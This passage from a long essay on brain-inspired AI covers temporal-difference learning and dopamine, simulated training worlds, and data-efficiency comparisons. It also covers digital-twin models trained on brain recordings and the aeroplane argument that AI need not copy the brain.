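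Jeff Hawkins, whose writing influenced Byrnes, holds a similar view. He proposes that the neocortex consists of many thousands of small columns, each of which learns models of objects by combining sensation with movement. The columns then combine their results to identify what is there. His Thousand Brains Project tries to build AI on these principles. Hawkins holds that the neocortex's model of the world has no goals of its own, and he sees this as a reason not to fear a machine that copies it. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex alone and that a useful machine will also need drives. Hawkins says little about how to design them.

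Adam Marblestone, in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, thinks AI researchers still have something to learn from the brain's drives. By his account, they have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but have done much less work on training signals, which indicate how well a system is doing. Survival and offspring come too late to serve as training signals for an animal. Animals instead inherit intermediate rewards for things like food, warmth, play and exploration.

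Byrnes tries to explain how an inborn circuit can reward something the animal had to learn about. For example, a scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed, even though the brainstem has no concept of a colleague. He proposes that the brain has hundreds or thousands of "Thought Assessors", circuits that learn to predict the Steering Subsystem's next action from activity in the Learning Subsystem. A baby laughs when something seems slightly dangerous but is basically safe, as in tickling, and an assessor learns which patterns of activity come before the laughter. Years later, a joke that produces similar patterns can trigger laughter too.

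Some evidence fits this picture. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as expected if most inborn detail is there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the bird's memory of a tutor's song, and this error signal weakens when the bird sings to a mate.

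None of this shows that the cortex starts from scratch. A brain could have both many specialised rewards and a lot of inborn knowledge, and the hypothalamus may need many cell types simply because it regulates so much of the body. Marblestone grants that the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated. He thinks testing it would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

Funding for such projects is uncertain. The Transmitter's *The State of Neuroscience* (2025) reports that neuroscience funding from the US National Institutes of Health rose from $4.2 billion in 2008 to $10.5 billion in 2024, though most of that money was not meant for AI. After the 2025 cuts, most of the researchers The Transmitter surveyed expected the American scientific workforce to shrink sharply. Private funders may fill part of the gap. Astera, where Byrnes works (Shapira, *The Man Who Might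 SOLVE AI Alignment*), has the billion-dollar programme for brain-inspired AGI mentioned earlier.

### The error signal that machines and dopamine neurons share

The best-known training signal common to AI and brains is the temporal-difference error. A learner that uses it constantly predicts how much reward is coming, and corrects each prediction as soon as the next one differs from it, without waiting for the reward itself. The error is

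δ = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the reward the learner predicts from its present situation, V(next) is its prediction one step later, and r is any reward it receives in between. The discount γ is a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. The learner raises V(now) if δ is positive, which means things are going better than predicted, and lowers it if δ is negative.

Suppose a monkey hears a bell, then sees a light, then gets juice worth 10 units. All its predictions start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each error changes the prediction by half the error. On the first trial, only the juice produces an error, which is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so the value of the light rises to 5. On the second trial, the light produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the bell starts to gain value because it leads to the light. The juice now produces an error of 10 − 5 = 5. The monkey can't tell when the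 bell will sound, so its prediction just before the bell stays at zero.

| Trial | Error at the bell | Error at the light | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| 2 | 0 | +4.5 | +5 |
| 3 | +2.0 | +4.5 | +2.5 |
| After many trials | +8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, juice withheld | +8.1 | 0 | −10 |

Dopamine neurons behave much like this. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded them in monkeys that were learning to expect juice after a signal. At first the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the signal and hardly reacted to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped at about the time the juice was due.

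The match isn't perfect. These neurons fire only a few spikes per second at rest, so their firing has less room to fall after a bad surprise than to rise after a good one. The equation also describes only a single error about total reward, but the findings in songbirds and flies show that dopamine carries more than that.

According to Hassabis and colleagues, the temporal-difference method came out of research on how animals behave in conditioning experiments. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto were particularly interested in second-order conditioning, in which an animal comes to value a signal because it predicts another signal, such as a bell that predicts a light. Neuroscientists later borrowed the method from AI to make sense of their dopamine recordings, and AI researchers used it for backgammon and Go.

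The recordings therefore confirmed that AI researchers had a good algorithm, but were not its source. This supports studying animals more than it supports the belief that better brain recordings will produce new algorithms. Experience replay is better evidence for that belief. DeepMind's Atari-playing program stored past moments of play and trained on them again later, an idea that Hassabis and colleagues trace to theories of how the hippocampus replays memories to the cortex.

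### Virtual worlds as training grounds

A system that learns from scratch needs plenty of experience, and robots are a slow and expensive way to get it. Ben Goertzel, whose company Novamente was developing AI for virtual worlds, told The Escapist (2007) that virtual robots were far more practical to control than real ones, because nobody had solved the problems of getting real robots to see and move around. IEET's *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008) reports his view that virtual worlds could be incubators for young AGIs and spare developers the trouble with sensors and motors.

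Goertzel also wanted people to teach the AIs. Digital Trends' *AIs May Call Virtual Worlds Home* describes the plan, in which AIs would learn in online worlds like Second Life by interacting with their surroundings and with human players. The first pupils were virtual animals that didn't use language, which Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues (2008) taught using the method in *An Integrative Methodology for Teaching Embodied Non-Linguistic Agents*. Online worlds of that period had cruder physics than robot simulators, which handled joints and tools better but couldn't let crowds of people log in and teach.

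*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring progress with an "embodied Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. The embodied version tests artificial animals, with robot or simulated bodies, which pass if their behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living animal. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees.

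Zador and colleagues propose starting with worms and flies, then moving on to fish, rodents and primates. For each species, researchers would film a wide range of natural behaviour and build a realistic body with muscles and tendons in a physics simulator. They would design its controller using brain recordings and wiring maps as hints, then compare the artificial animal's behaviour with the films. Zador and colleagues expect matching animals' perception and movement to be most of the work towards general AI, and the step from there to human intelligence to be considerably smaller.

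Byrnes would skip much of this. Dam-building depends heavily on a beaver's drives, which an AGI doesn't need. AI progress since 2022 also hasn't followed the order that Zador and colleagues hoped for. Language models now do a lot of abstract work, while robots still struggle with open-ended physical jobs. The test is a good way to check whether a machine has an animal's skills. But it looks only at behaviour, so an artificial beaver could pass with nothing brain-like inside it, and a pass would be weak evidence that copying brains was the way to get those skills.

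Bing Brunton makes a more basic argument for bodies in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which is that embodiment may be necessary for intelligence because every system that people agree is intelligent has a body. She adds that a body's mechanics can simplify what the nervous system has to control. Her group and its collaborators are building a model of a fruit fly that joins brain and body. The argument from known intelligent systems is suggestive, but those systems also all evolved, and few people would conclude that AI has to evolve.

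Simulators have become a standard place to train AI, though mostly without brain models. The June 2026 essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes several examples. DreamerV3, from 2023, learned from on-screen images to predict how Minecraft responds to actions, then practised inside its own predictions. Finding diamonds in the game takes thousands of decisions, and DreamerV3 was the first system to do it without human demonstrations. Its successor, Dreamer 4, also found diamonds in 2025, after learning from 2,500 hours of recorded human play without interacting with the game during training.

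EfficientZero V2 also plans with a learned model of its world. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15 of them. It did badly in games where rewards are rare and the player has to explore. In Private Eye, for example, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for humans. Outside games, the self-driving car company Waymo trains its driving software on billions of miles in a simulator that generates camera and laser-scanner data.

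Goertzel was right that simulated worlds would be practical places to train AI. But these systems learn mainly from scores and recordings, whereas he imagined AIs learning from human teachers. They also borrow only broad ideas from neuroscience, such as replay and planning with a model of the world, so they are better evidence for training in virtual worlds than for copying the brain's algorithms.

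### Twenty watts and a childhood of data

Efficiency is probably the most popular argument for learning from the brain. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Zador and colleagues compare this with training the language model GPT-3, which used over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a brain for about 5,700 years. They attribute part of the difference to how rarely neurons fire. A typical neuron in the cortex may fire less than once a second, and it uses far less energy when silent.

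That comparison overstates the brain's energy advantage. A brain uses about 3 megawatt-hours in its first eighteen years, so training GPT-3 took as much energy as some 320 childhoods. But its developer had to train it only once and could then copy the result for millions of users, whereas every human has to learn from the beginning. The 20-watt figure also leaves out the energy used by the rest of the body and by our ancestors while the brain evolved.

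AGI also doesn't have to match the brain's efficiency to be useful. In the discussion under *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, one commenter estimates that a computer could use 10,000 times as much power as a brain before its electricity cost as much as a minimum-wage worker. The computer would then draw 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Low power matters much more in a battery-powered robot than in a data centre.

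A stronger argument is that children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the data used to train language models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood. Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls the gap close to a million-fold, though it would be 50,000-fold for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens.

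Patel answers the objection that evolution has already trained the child by arguing that the genome is too small for this to explain much. It has about three billion letters, which is under one gigabyte at two bits per letter, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution can't have stored the equivalent of a trained network in the genes, but it could have stored a good learning algorithm, a rough layout and a set of rewards, which is more or less what Byrnes and Marblestone want to copy.

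But a little inherited information can greatly reduce the experience a learner needs if it points them in the right direction, so we can't judge how much evolution contributed from the size of the genome alone. Prior knowledge does help people learn quickly. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, who disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise ladders, enemies or keys. Players took over twenty minutes to finish the disguised version, compared with under two for the original. The experiment doesn't show how much of this knowledge the players had inherited and how much they had learned as children.

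Children also see, hear and touch. The same essay estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a large training text contains. But Patel and Byrnes both point out that people who are blind or deafblind are about as intelligent as anyone else, even though Byrnes estimates that vision supplies over 99% of sensory data. So the amount of sensory data can't explain human intelligence. This evidence doesn't weaken the argument for embodiment, because blind children still act on the world and find out what happens, which a model that only reads text doesn't do.

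Perhaps brains need less data because they are bigger. They have some 150 trillion synapses, perhaps 15 times the number of parameters in the largest models, and bigger networks learn more from each example. The usual scaling law predicts a model's error, or loss, from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is error that no amount of training can remove. In a model that makes the best use of its computing budget, the other two terms are about equal. An infinitely large network would have no A term, so its B term could double without raising the loss. With β at 0.28, the value DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, D could then shrink by a factor of 2^(1/0.28), or about 12. Patel, who puts the factor at about 10, concludes that size can't explain a gap of thousands or more. His conclusion assumes that brains follow the same law as today's models. Gwern,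 in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, suggests that they don't, because a brain is a hugely oversized network that learns at a very high rate from small, varied and carefully filtered data.

The million-fold figure therefore doesn't fairly measure how much better the brain's algorithms are, because it ignores what children inherit, what they see and how big their brains are. A gap probably remains after allowing for all this, but nobody has a good estimate of its size, and many of the known ways to reduce it need more computation per example.

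Learning to drive may be the clearest test. A teenager needs a few dozen hours, while Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles. Byrnes agrees that the comparison isn't fair, because the teenager has been learning about the world for 16 years or more. But he points out that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years learning from virtual worlds, books and videos and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The *Dissolving* essay replies that there is a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with a few familiar additions and about two years of varied driving, could learn to drive as well as a person.

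## The case for learning a simulator from brain recordings

Copying the brain's algorithms requires finding them first. Some researchers want to skip that step by recording a lot of brain activity and training a large neural network to predict it. They argue that a network that predicts well enough will respond the way the brain does, even if nobody has mapped the brain's wiring or identified its algorithms.

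Language models learned grammar, many facts and a fair amount of reasoning by predicting the next word in an enormous quantity of text, without being programmed with the rules of grammar. Brain recordings hold more information about the brain than text does, which holds only a little, so a network that learned to predict recordings in the same way might think more like a person.

Neuroscientists often call such a model a digital twin. They train it on recordings from one brain, then use it to predict how that brain will respond to something new. Ruohan Zhang, a researcher at Warwick, uses the term more strictly. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, Zhang thinks a twin must represent one specific person and keep receiving new measurements as that person's brain changes. Most models that researchers call twins don't meet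 this definition, because nobody updates them after training.

### Recording, training and testing

Visual neurons are the usual starting point, because experimenters can control exactly what an animal sees. Some researchers take a network trained for another task, such as recognising objects, and test whether its internal features predict the neurons' activity. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* contrasts this "task-driven" approach with a "data-driven" one, in which the network learns directly from pairs of stimuli and responses. The best models of mouse neurons are now data-driven.

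The first step is to record neurons. For *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, researchers showed six mice tens of thousands of natural images and filmed 29,608 neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process visual input. They kept 500 images for testing and showed each one ten times. A neuron's response varies even when the image is the same, so the repeats show how much of the response depends on the image. Only 14,504 of the neurons, just under half, responded reliably enough for the analysis.

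The next step is to train a network with two main parts. A shared core turns the image into a set of features, such as edges and textures, and every neuron in the model draws on the same core. Each neuron also has its own readout, which looks at one location in the image and adds up the features there:

prediction = w₁ · h₁(x, y) + w₂ · h₂(x, y) + … + w₅₁₂ · h₅₁₂(x, y)

Here x and y are the coordinates of the spot in the visual field that the neuron responds to, each h is the strength of one feature at that spot, and each w is that feature's weight for this neuron. The number of features, 512, comes from the mouse model described below. Training adjusts the core and the readouts until the predictions match the recordings.

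Sharing the core greatly reduces the data needed from each new mouse. An hour of recording isn't enough to learn from scratch how a mouse sees, but different mice see in similar ways. Researchers can therefore freeze a core trained on several mice and fit only the readouts for a new one, along with a few parts that handle the animal's gaze and alertness. Each readout has 514 numbers to fit. Sixteen minutes of recording at 6.3 frames per second gives about 6,000 measurements of each neuron, which is a reasonable amount for fitting them.

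Finally, the researchers test the model on stimuli that it didn't train on. They usually report a normalised correlation, which is the correlation between predicted and actual responses divided by the correlation that a perfect model would reach, given the noise. If a perfect model would reach 0.6, a raw correlation of 0.45 gives a normalised correlation of 0.75.

### A model of the mouse visual cortex

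The most thorough test so far is a "foundation model", a model that researchers train on broad data and can then adapt to new uses. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, used calcium imaging to record about 135,000 neurons in 14 awake mice. Each mouse watched videos with its head held still above a treadmill. The videos included *Mad Max*, according to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*.

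The core learned from eight of these mice, using more than 900 minutes of video responses from around 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. One extra module used eye tracking to work out what the screen looked like from the mouse's position. Another used the mouse's running speed and pupil width, which indicate how alert it is. Accuracy fell by only 2.3% without the eye-tracking module and 2.8% without the alertness module. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over earlier models to the larger dataset, though their network was still 25–46% more accurate than the previous best model when trained on the same data.

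They then froze the core and adapted it to mice that were not in its training data. For comparison, they trained separate models from scratch on each new mouse.

| Test | Model trained on one mouse | Model with the shared core |
|---|---|---|
| Recording needed to pass 0.65 on new natural videos | over 60 minutes | under 30 minutes |
| Recording needed to pass 0.55 on drifting striped patches | over an hour | 16 minutes |
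| Accuracy for the mouse in the MICrONS wiring project | 0.48–0.65 | 0.58–0.76 |

The result on the striped patches is more interesting because every part of the model had trained only on natural videos. The model also beat the single-mouse models on still photographs, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and clouds of drifting dots. Earlier models trained on natural videos had performed poorly on artificial stimuli like these.

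Wang and colleagues also repeated some classic experiments inside the model. Many visual neurons respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. The researchers measured the preferred angles of about 30,000 neurons in three living mice and compared them with the model's predictions. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences, the model's typical error was 4 degrees. For the 43% that met a looser cut-off, it was 7 degrees.

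These results are impressive, but for a typical neuron the model still explains only about half of the variation that a perfect model would. That share is the square of the normalised correlation, so a score of 0.65 means about 42% and a score of 0.76 means about 58%.

The model's weights also carried information about anatomy, although the model had trained on no anatomical data. Wang and colleagues treated each neuron's 512 weights as a "functional barcode" that describes what the neuron responds to. They checked the barcodes against the anatomy of the MICrONS mouse, whose cortex other researchers later sliced and mapped. From the barcodes alone, a simple classifier picked the right one of four visual areas 68% of the time (25% by chance) and the right one of eleven cell types 32% of the time (9% by chance).

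A classifier given both a neuron's depth and its barcode predicted cell type better than one given only the depth. The researchers made this comparison because different types sit at different depths and the recordings get noisier further down, so the original classifier might have been using noise to guess depth. Related studies used the barcodes to predict the shapes of some neurons' branches. They also predicted connections between neurons more accurately than physical closeness alone would allow.

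This is good evidence that enough activity data can reveal some of the underlying structure. Activity data doesn't make a wiring diagram redundant, though, since the classifier still got the cell type wrong about two times in three. The model also covers only excitatory neurons in part of the visual system, in mice passively watching a screen. In an Allen Institute article, Andreas Tolias, whose laboratory made the recordings, describes a much more ambitious goal of building brain foundation models that would span behaviour, neural activity and even molecules.

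### From mice to people

Nobody can record thousands of single neurons in a healthy person, so models of human brains have to predict coarser signals. The most common is functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain called voxels. Researchers have used AI to model such data for about a decade, according to Shailee Jain in UCSF Magazine's *building a silicon brain*.

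In one recent example, researchers at Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science built the Universal Brain Encoder, which predicts how each voxel will respond to an image. According to Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity*, the encoder learns a list of numbers for each voxel that describes what the voxel responds to, much like the barcodes in the mouse model. It can also transfer what it learns between people and between scanners. A companion system, Brain-IT, reconstructs a picture from the scan of someone looking at it.

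Brain-IT's pictures are easy to over-interpret. An image generator produces them, so some of the detail probably comes from the generator's training on photographs rather than from the brain. The system also can't recover memories or imagined scenes.

Stanford University has a much bigger plan, the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which its Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced on 2 November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team wants to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train a foundation model on it. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary are paying for much of the work, and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai is also contributing. Stanford won't disclose the amount.

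The team will combine two kinds of scanner. A 7-tesla fMRI machine, which has a much stronger magnet than an ordinary one, can locate activity to about a millimetre but is slow to register changes. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors outside the head to measure the tiny magnetic fields that active neurons produce. It tracks activity millisecond by millisecond but doesn't locate it well. Stanford will use a wearable MEG scanner that lets people move more naturally.

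Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments, each covering a different area of mental life. In the first, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, attend to parts of them, answer memory questions and describe what they experienced. The team will test the resulting model on conditions absent from its training data and on other groups' data, and will compare it with simpler models. The team also promises to release its data and models.

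The Transmitter reports that questions remain about the project's feasibility and scientific usefulness. The schedule is demanding, because recording 14,000 hours in five years requires about 54 hours of recording a week. Chan (2026) reported in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants nine days after the launch. Each person will also go through the two scanners at different times, so the model will have to combine recordings of two separate experiences, which will differ because people don't think exactly the same thoughts when they see a scene again.

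The project's usefulness for AI depends on whether such scans contain enough information about what neurons do. The Stanford team thinks a model can make up for some of what the scanners miss. The team's "super-resolution" hypothesis is that a model trained to match fMRI, MEG and behaviour at once will describe brain activity in finer detail than any of the recordings it learned from, perhaps as well as electrodes inside the brain could.

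### How much each method captures

A rough calculation shows how much data the hypothesis requires. It assumes that an fMRI machine divides a brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres into one-millimetre voxels and scans all of them every two seconds. This produces 600,000 values per second, each averaged over some 70,000 neurons. A MEG helmet is assumed to have 200 sensors, each read a thousand times a second. The implant figures are based on Neuralink's device, which has 1,024 electrodes, with one value per electrode per millisecond for whether it detects a spike. The mouse figures come from Wang and colleagues, who filmed about 9,100 neurons in a typical new mouse.

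| Method | Values per second | What one value reflects | Single neurons covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI (human) | 600,000 | blood oxygen around 70,000 neurons | none |
| MEG (human) | 200,000 | the summed fields of a large area | none |
| Implant (human) | 1 million, mostly zeros | spikes from one or a few neurons | about 1,000 of 86 billion |
| Calcium imaging (mouse) | 58,000 | the recent activity of one neuron | about 9,000 of 70 million |

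fMRI captures ten times as much raw data as the mouse recordings. But blood oxygen takes several seconds to rise and fall, so each scan largely repeats the one before. An even bigger problem is that each voxel averages over many neurons. Even in a tiny voxel with only 100 neurons, 10 of them active, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose those 10, and all of them could produce the same fMRI value. More hours in the scanner will reduce the noise in that value, but they can't by themselves show which 10 were active.

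Supporters of super-resolution can reply that most of those 17 trillion patterns would be useless to the brain. If a model also has to recognise the scene, remember it and describe it, only some patterns of activity will work. Networks trained to recognise objects often develop internal features that resemble those of visual neurons, which gives this argument some support. The hypothesis is still untested, but researchers could test it by comparing the model's predictions with recordings from patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

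Zhang's review proposes a more cautious approach that combines electron microscopy of small pieces of tissue, statistical maps of cell types and connections across larger regions, and MRI of a particular person's whole brain. Much of the fine detail in this hybrid would be filled in with data from other people's brains.

Some researchers already build simpler twins from brain scans. ABC Color's *Crean 7.000 cerebros digitales ‘gemelos’ para investigar la mente humana* (2026) reports that an international team made them for almost 7,000 people in 16 countries. Each twin consists of equations for 90 connected brain regions, which the team adjusted until the simulated fMRI signal resembled the person's own resting scan. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* reports that in a check on 2,018 of the participants, personal models fitted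 the scans 12% better on average than models of a whole group.

These twins may help explain why some people develop dementia. But they offer little as a route to AI, because each region represents almost a billion neurons and different settings of the equations can produce the same signal.

Companies are collecting even more data with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. The Israeli start-up Hemispheric says it trained its 6-billion-parameter model, Descartes, on 250,000 hours of recordings from more than 100,000 people. That is about two and a half hours per person, compared with 140 in Stanford's plan. *A Face ID pioneer's NeuroAI startup raises $52M* (Dina, 2026) describes how Descartes turns a 15-minute recording into measurements that could help doctors assess conditions such as depression and Alzheimer's disease, so it isn't a simulator.

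Another company, Conduit, gathered about 10,000 hours of recordings to train a model that turns thoughts into text. The model began to work across different people and recording booths after about 4,000 to 5,000 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *basement lab produces 10000 hours of neural data*. If that holds up, large datasets can overcome some of the differences between people, as they did between mice, though they don't make scalp recordings more detailed.

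### What brain–computer interfaces could add

Brain–computer interfaces connect a brain to a computer, often through electrodes inside the skull. They are one of the few ways to record spikes from a living person's neurons over months or years, including while the person talks or plans a movement. Many can also stimulate the brain, which would let researchers see what happens when they change its activity.

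PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) lists $4.32 billion in financing for 31 brain-computer interface companies, including $1.24 billion for Neuralink. But these companies mostly build medical devices, so they put electrodes where patients need them, such as in areas that control movement or speech. A model of general intelligence would need recordings from many other regions. Recording even one in every thousand neurons across a single human brain would take about 84,000 devices with 1,024 electrodes each.

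Brain interfaces could add far more hours of data than laboratories can collect. If a thousand people each wore a recording device for eight hours a day, they would produce nearly 3 million hours in a year, about 200 times as much as Stanford plans to collect in five years. But people would need a reason to wear one. In 2018, the writer Gwern imagined an interface that records your brain activity as you read. If you tried to remember an article a year later, similar brain activity would bring it up on the screen. Such a product would produce labeled recordings, because the computer would also have a record of what the user was looking at.

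### Training AI to imitate the brain

Gwern wanted to use brain signals to teach a network how people in general process information, more than to copy a particular person. Researchers would show the same images to many people and record their brains. They would briefly train a network to produce activity similar to one person's recordings, then train it the same way on the next person's. Over time the network should learn what all the brains have in common. Researchers would then test whether it learns new tasks from fewer examples than an ordinary network needs. He saw this as a neglected middle ground between ordinary deep learning and whole-brain emulation.

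One commenter replied that such models would reproduce brain activity too crudely to capture the logic behind it, so they might guess what someone is looking at but couldn't think through a hard new problem. Gwern countered that hardly anyone had worked on the idea, so it was unfair to expect it to match standard methods yet. He was surprised that brain signals helped at all with classifying images or music.

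Some of the results that impressed Gwern turned out to be wrong. In one well-known series of papers, researchers claimed they could tell from EEG what kind of object a person was looking at. They had shown all the pictures of one kind together in a block, and because EEG signals drift over time, a classifier could recognise the block without learning anything about the pictures. Li and colleagues showed in 2018 that the method failed when pictures of different kinds appeared in random order. They also found that an image classifier built on random codes worked as well as one built on the EEG data. Gwern later added this finding to the discussion, though he still thought the idea was sound.

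Imitating human behaviour is easier, because choices are much cheaper to record than brain activity. In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published a model called Centaur in *Nature*. They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, to predict what participants would choose next in 160 psychology experiments. The training data described the experiments in writing and included over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. In almost all of the experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data it hadn't trained on better than psychologists' specialised models did. It still predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task. The extra training also made the model's internal activity a better predictor of people's fMRI recordings.

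Critics doubt that Centaur works like a human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave it a memory test in which people can usually repeat about seven digits, and it repeated as many as 256. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to give the same answer every time, but Centaur often kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions. It had probably learned statistical patterns in the answers, which can allow a model to predict them very well without understanding the task.

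Centaur is still useful for predicting choices in ordinary psychology experiments, which is what its developers trained it to do. But its memory for digits shows that a model can match people on 160 experiments without sharing one of the most familiar limits of human thought.

### Outside the training data

The mouse model, which was learned from recordings, is clearly no more than a simulation. Its neurons have no connections between them, because each one only receives features from the core. A researcher could delete half of the neurons without changing the predictions for the others, whereas silencing half of the neurons in a living cortex would disrupt the rest.

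That matters for Stanford's plans because Daniel Yamins, one of the project's scientists, wants a model that doctors can use to find where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. As Zanichelli and colleagues warned, passive recordings often aren't enough to build such a model, and brain–computer interfaces may be the best way to disturb human brain circuits and record the effects.

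The mouse model can't act, either. It uses the animal's running speed as an input, so it predicts what visual neurons do while the mouse runs, but not when the mouse will start running. A machine with human-like intelligence has to choose its own actions. Researchers could train a model to produce behaviour as well, or to forecast brain activity from earlier activity, as some already do with zebrafish larvae. Small errors would then feed into later predictions and could grow.

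Even a detailed recording can also miss memories, because it covers only what the brain did at the time. If a person never thinks about their first school during 140 hours of scanning, the scans contain little or nothing about it, and anything the model outputs about the school will be made up, as with the language model trained on a diary. A connectome might capture such memories, since they presumably still exist in the synapses when unused.

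This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy a particular person. It matters much less for AGI, which needs a human ability to learn and reason, not someone's memories of school. But the recordings then have to show people learning and reasoning, and the model has to pick up how they do it instead of memorising the results. The mouse model did generalise beyond its training data, from videos to striped patches, but that is a small step compared with learning an unfamiliar skill. Stanford could run a test closer to skill learning by leaving whole kinds of task out of training and checking whether its model predicts how people's brain activity changes as they get better at those tasks.

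## The case that AI does not need the brain

The routes to AI described so far all assume that the brain is worth copying in some form. Sceptics reply that engineers often match nature without copying it, usually citing the aeroplane. They can also point out that the most capable AI systems of 2026 owe little to recent neuroscience.

### Aircraft and birds

*Turing Test Considered Harmful*, a 1995 paper by the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, develops the comparison in detail. For centuries people tried to build machines that flew like birds. Some put a beak on the front, and flapping wings appear in Leonardo da Vinci's notebooks and in a 1911 textbook on aeroplane design. Hayes and Ford think this made sense at first, because nobody knew how birds flew and inventors might as well copy everything and find out which parts mattered.

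By their account, flight advanced quickly once inventors stopped imitating birds and pursued functional goals. The Wright brothers solved the problems of lift, power-to-weight ratio and stability one at a time, using things no bird has, such as vertical fins and launch catapults. The aerofoil, the wing shape that produces lift, came from experiments with artificial flyers. A bird's wing is too flexible and complicated to suggest the idea, but anyone who already knows about aerofoils can see one in a gull's wing. Similarly, neuroscientists made sense of their dopamine recordings using a learning method from AI.

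Birds played some part in the Wrights' big advance, which was controlling roll. The Smithsonian's *The Wright Brothers* describes a letter in which Wilbur Wright explained how a buzzard turns by twisting one wing tip up and the other down. The National Park Service's *The Road to the First Flight* credits the idea of twisting an aeroplane's wings partly to his watching birds and partly to his idly twisting a box. The Henry Ford's *What if bicycles held the secret to human flight* credits the box, because watching birds had never produced the breakthrough the brothers hoped for. In either version, the Wrights learned from birds what a wing should do and from the box how to build one that did it. NeuroAI researchers want roughly the kind of help from brains that the Wrights got from birds.

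The comparison is also weak because intelligence is much harder to measure than flight. The Wrights could measure lift in a wind tunnel and see whether a glider stayed up. AI has no equivalent of aerodynamics to predict which designs will be intelligent. The aeroplane therefore proves only that a machine can match some natural abilities by other means, and the evidence on whether intelligence is one of them has to come from the progress of AI itself.

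### What AI took from neuroscience

AI has drawn on brain research, but most of that influence is old. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, credits breakthroughs in neuroscience with enabling much of deep learning's progress. *The Computational Lens* (2023) traces several famous AI designs to research on brains and behaviour, and *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (2020) begins this history with McCulloch and Pitts.

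| Idea in current AI | Date | Link to brains or behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial neurons | 1943 | A simplified account of real neurons |
| The perceptron, an early network that learns | 1950s | Modelled on neurons |
| Convolutional networks | 1980s | Drew on studies of the visual system |
| Temporal-difference learning | 1980s | Drew on experiments in animal conditioning |
| Backpropagation, the standard way to train networks | 1980s | Weak: whether brains do anything similar is disputed |
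| Attention in the transformer | 2017 | A loose analogy with human attention |

The last entry matters most today, because nearly all leading language models are descended from the transformer. When such a model processes "it" in "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", it compares that word with the earlier ones and gives each a weight. The model might then update its representation of "it" like this:

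new "it" = old "it" + 0.8 · trophy + 0.1 · suitcase + 0.1 · (everything else)

Human attention is limited, so people who attend to one conversation miss most of another. A transformer computes attention weights for every word, many times in each layer. Both kinds of attention select what is relevant, but nobody found the transformer's formula by recording neurons.

The dates also suggest that a lack of computing power and data was holding AI back. Convolutional networks had existed for more than twenty years when one trained on graphics chips, with over a million labelled photographs, transformed image recognition in 2012. GPT-3, from 2020, had almost the same architecture as GPT-2 but more than 100 times as many parameters, and it could perform many tasks when given a few examples in its prompt. Richard Sutton, who helped to invent temporal-difference learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The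 Bitter Lesson* that methods which make good use of more computing power keep beating methods that build in people's ideas about how minds work.

Nobody can say exactly how much of AI's progress is due to ideas from brain and animal research. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, a method that goes back to animal research, to teach language models to reason. But the idea had been available for decades, so it can't by itself explain why progress came when it did. More computing, more data and a lot of engineering explain the timing better.

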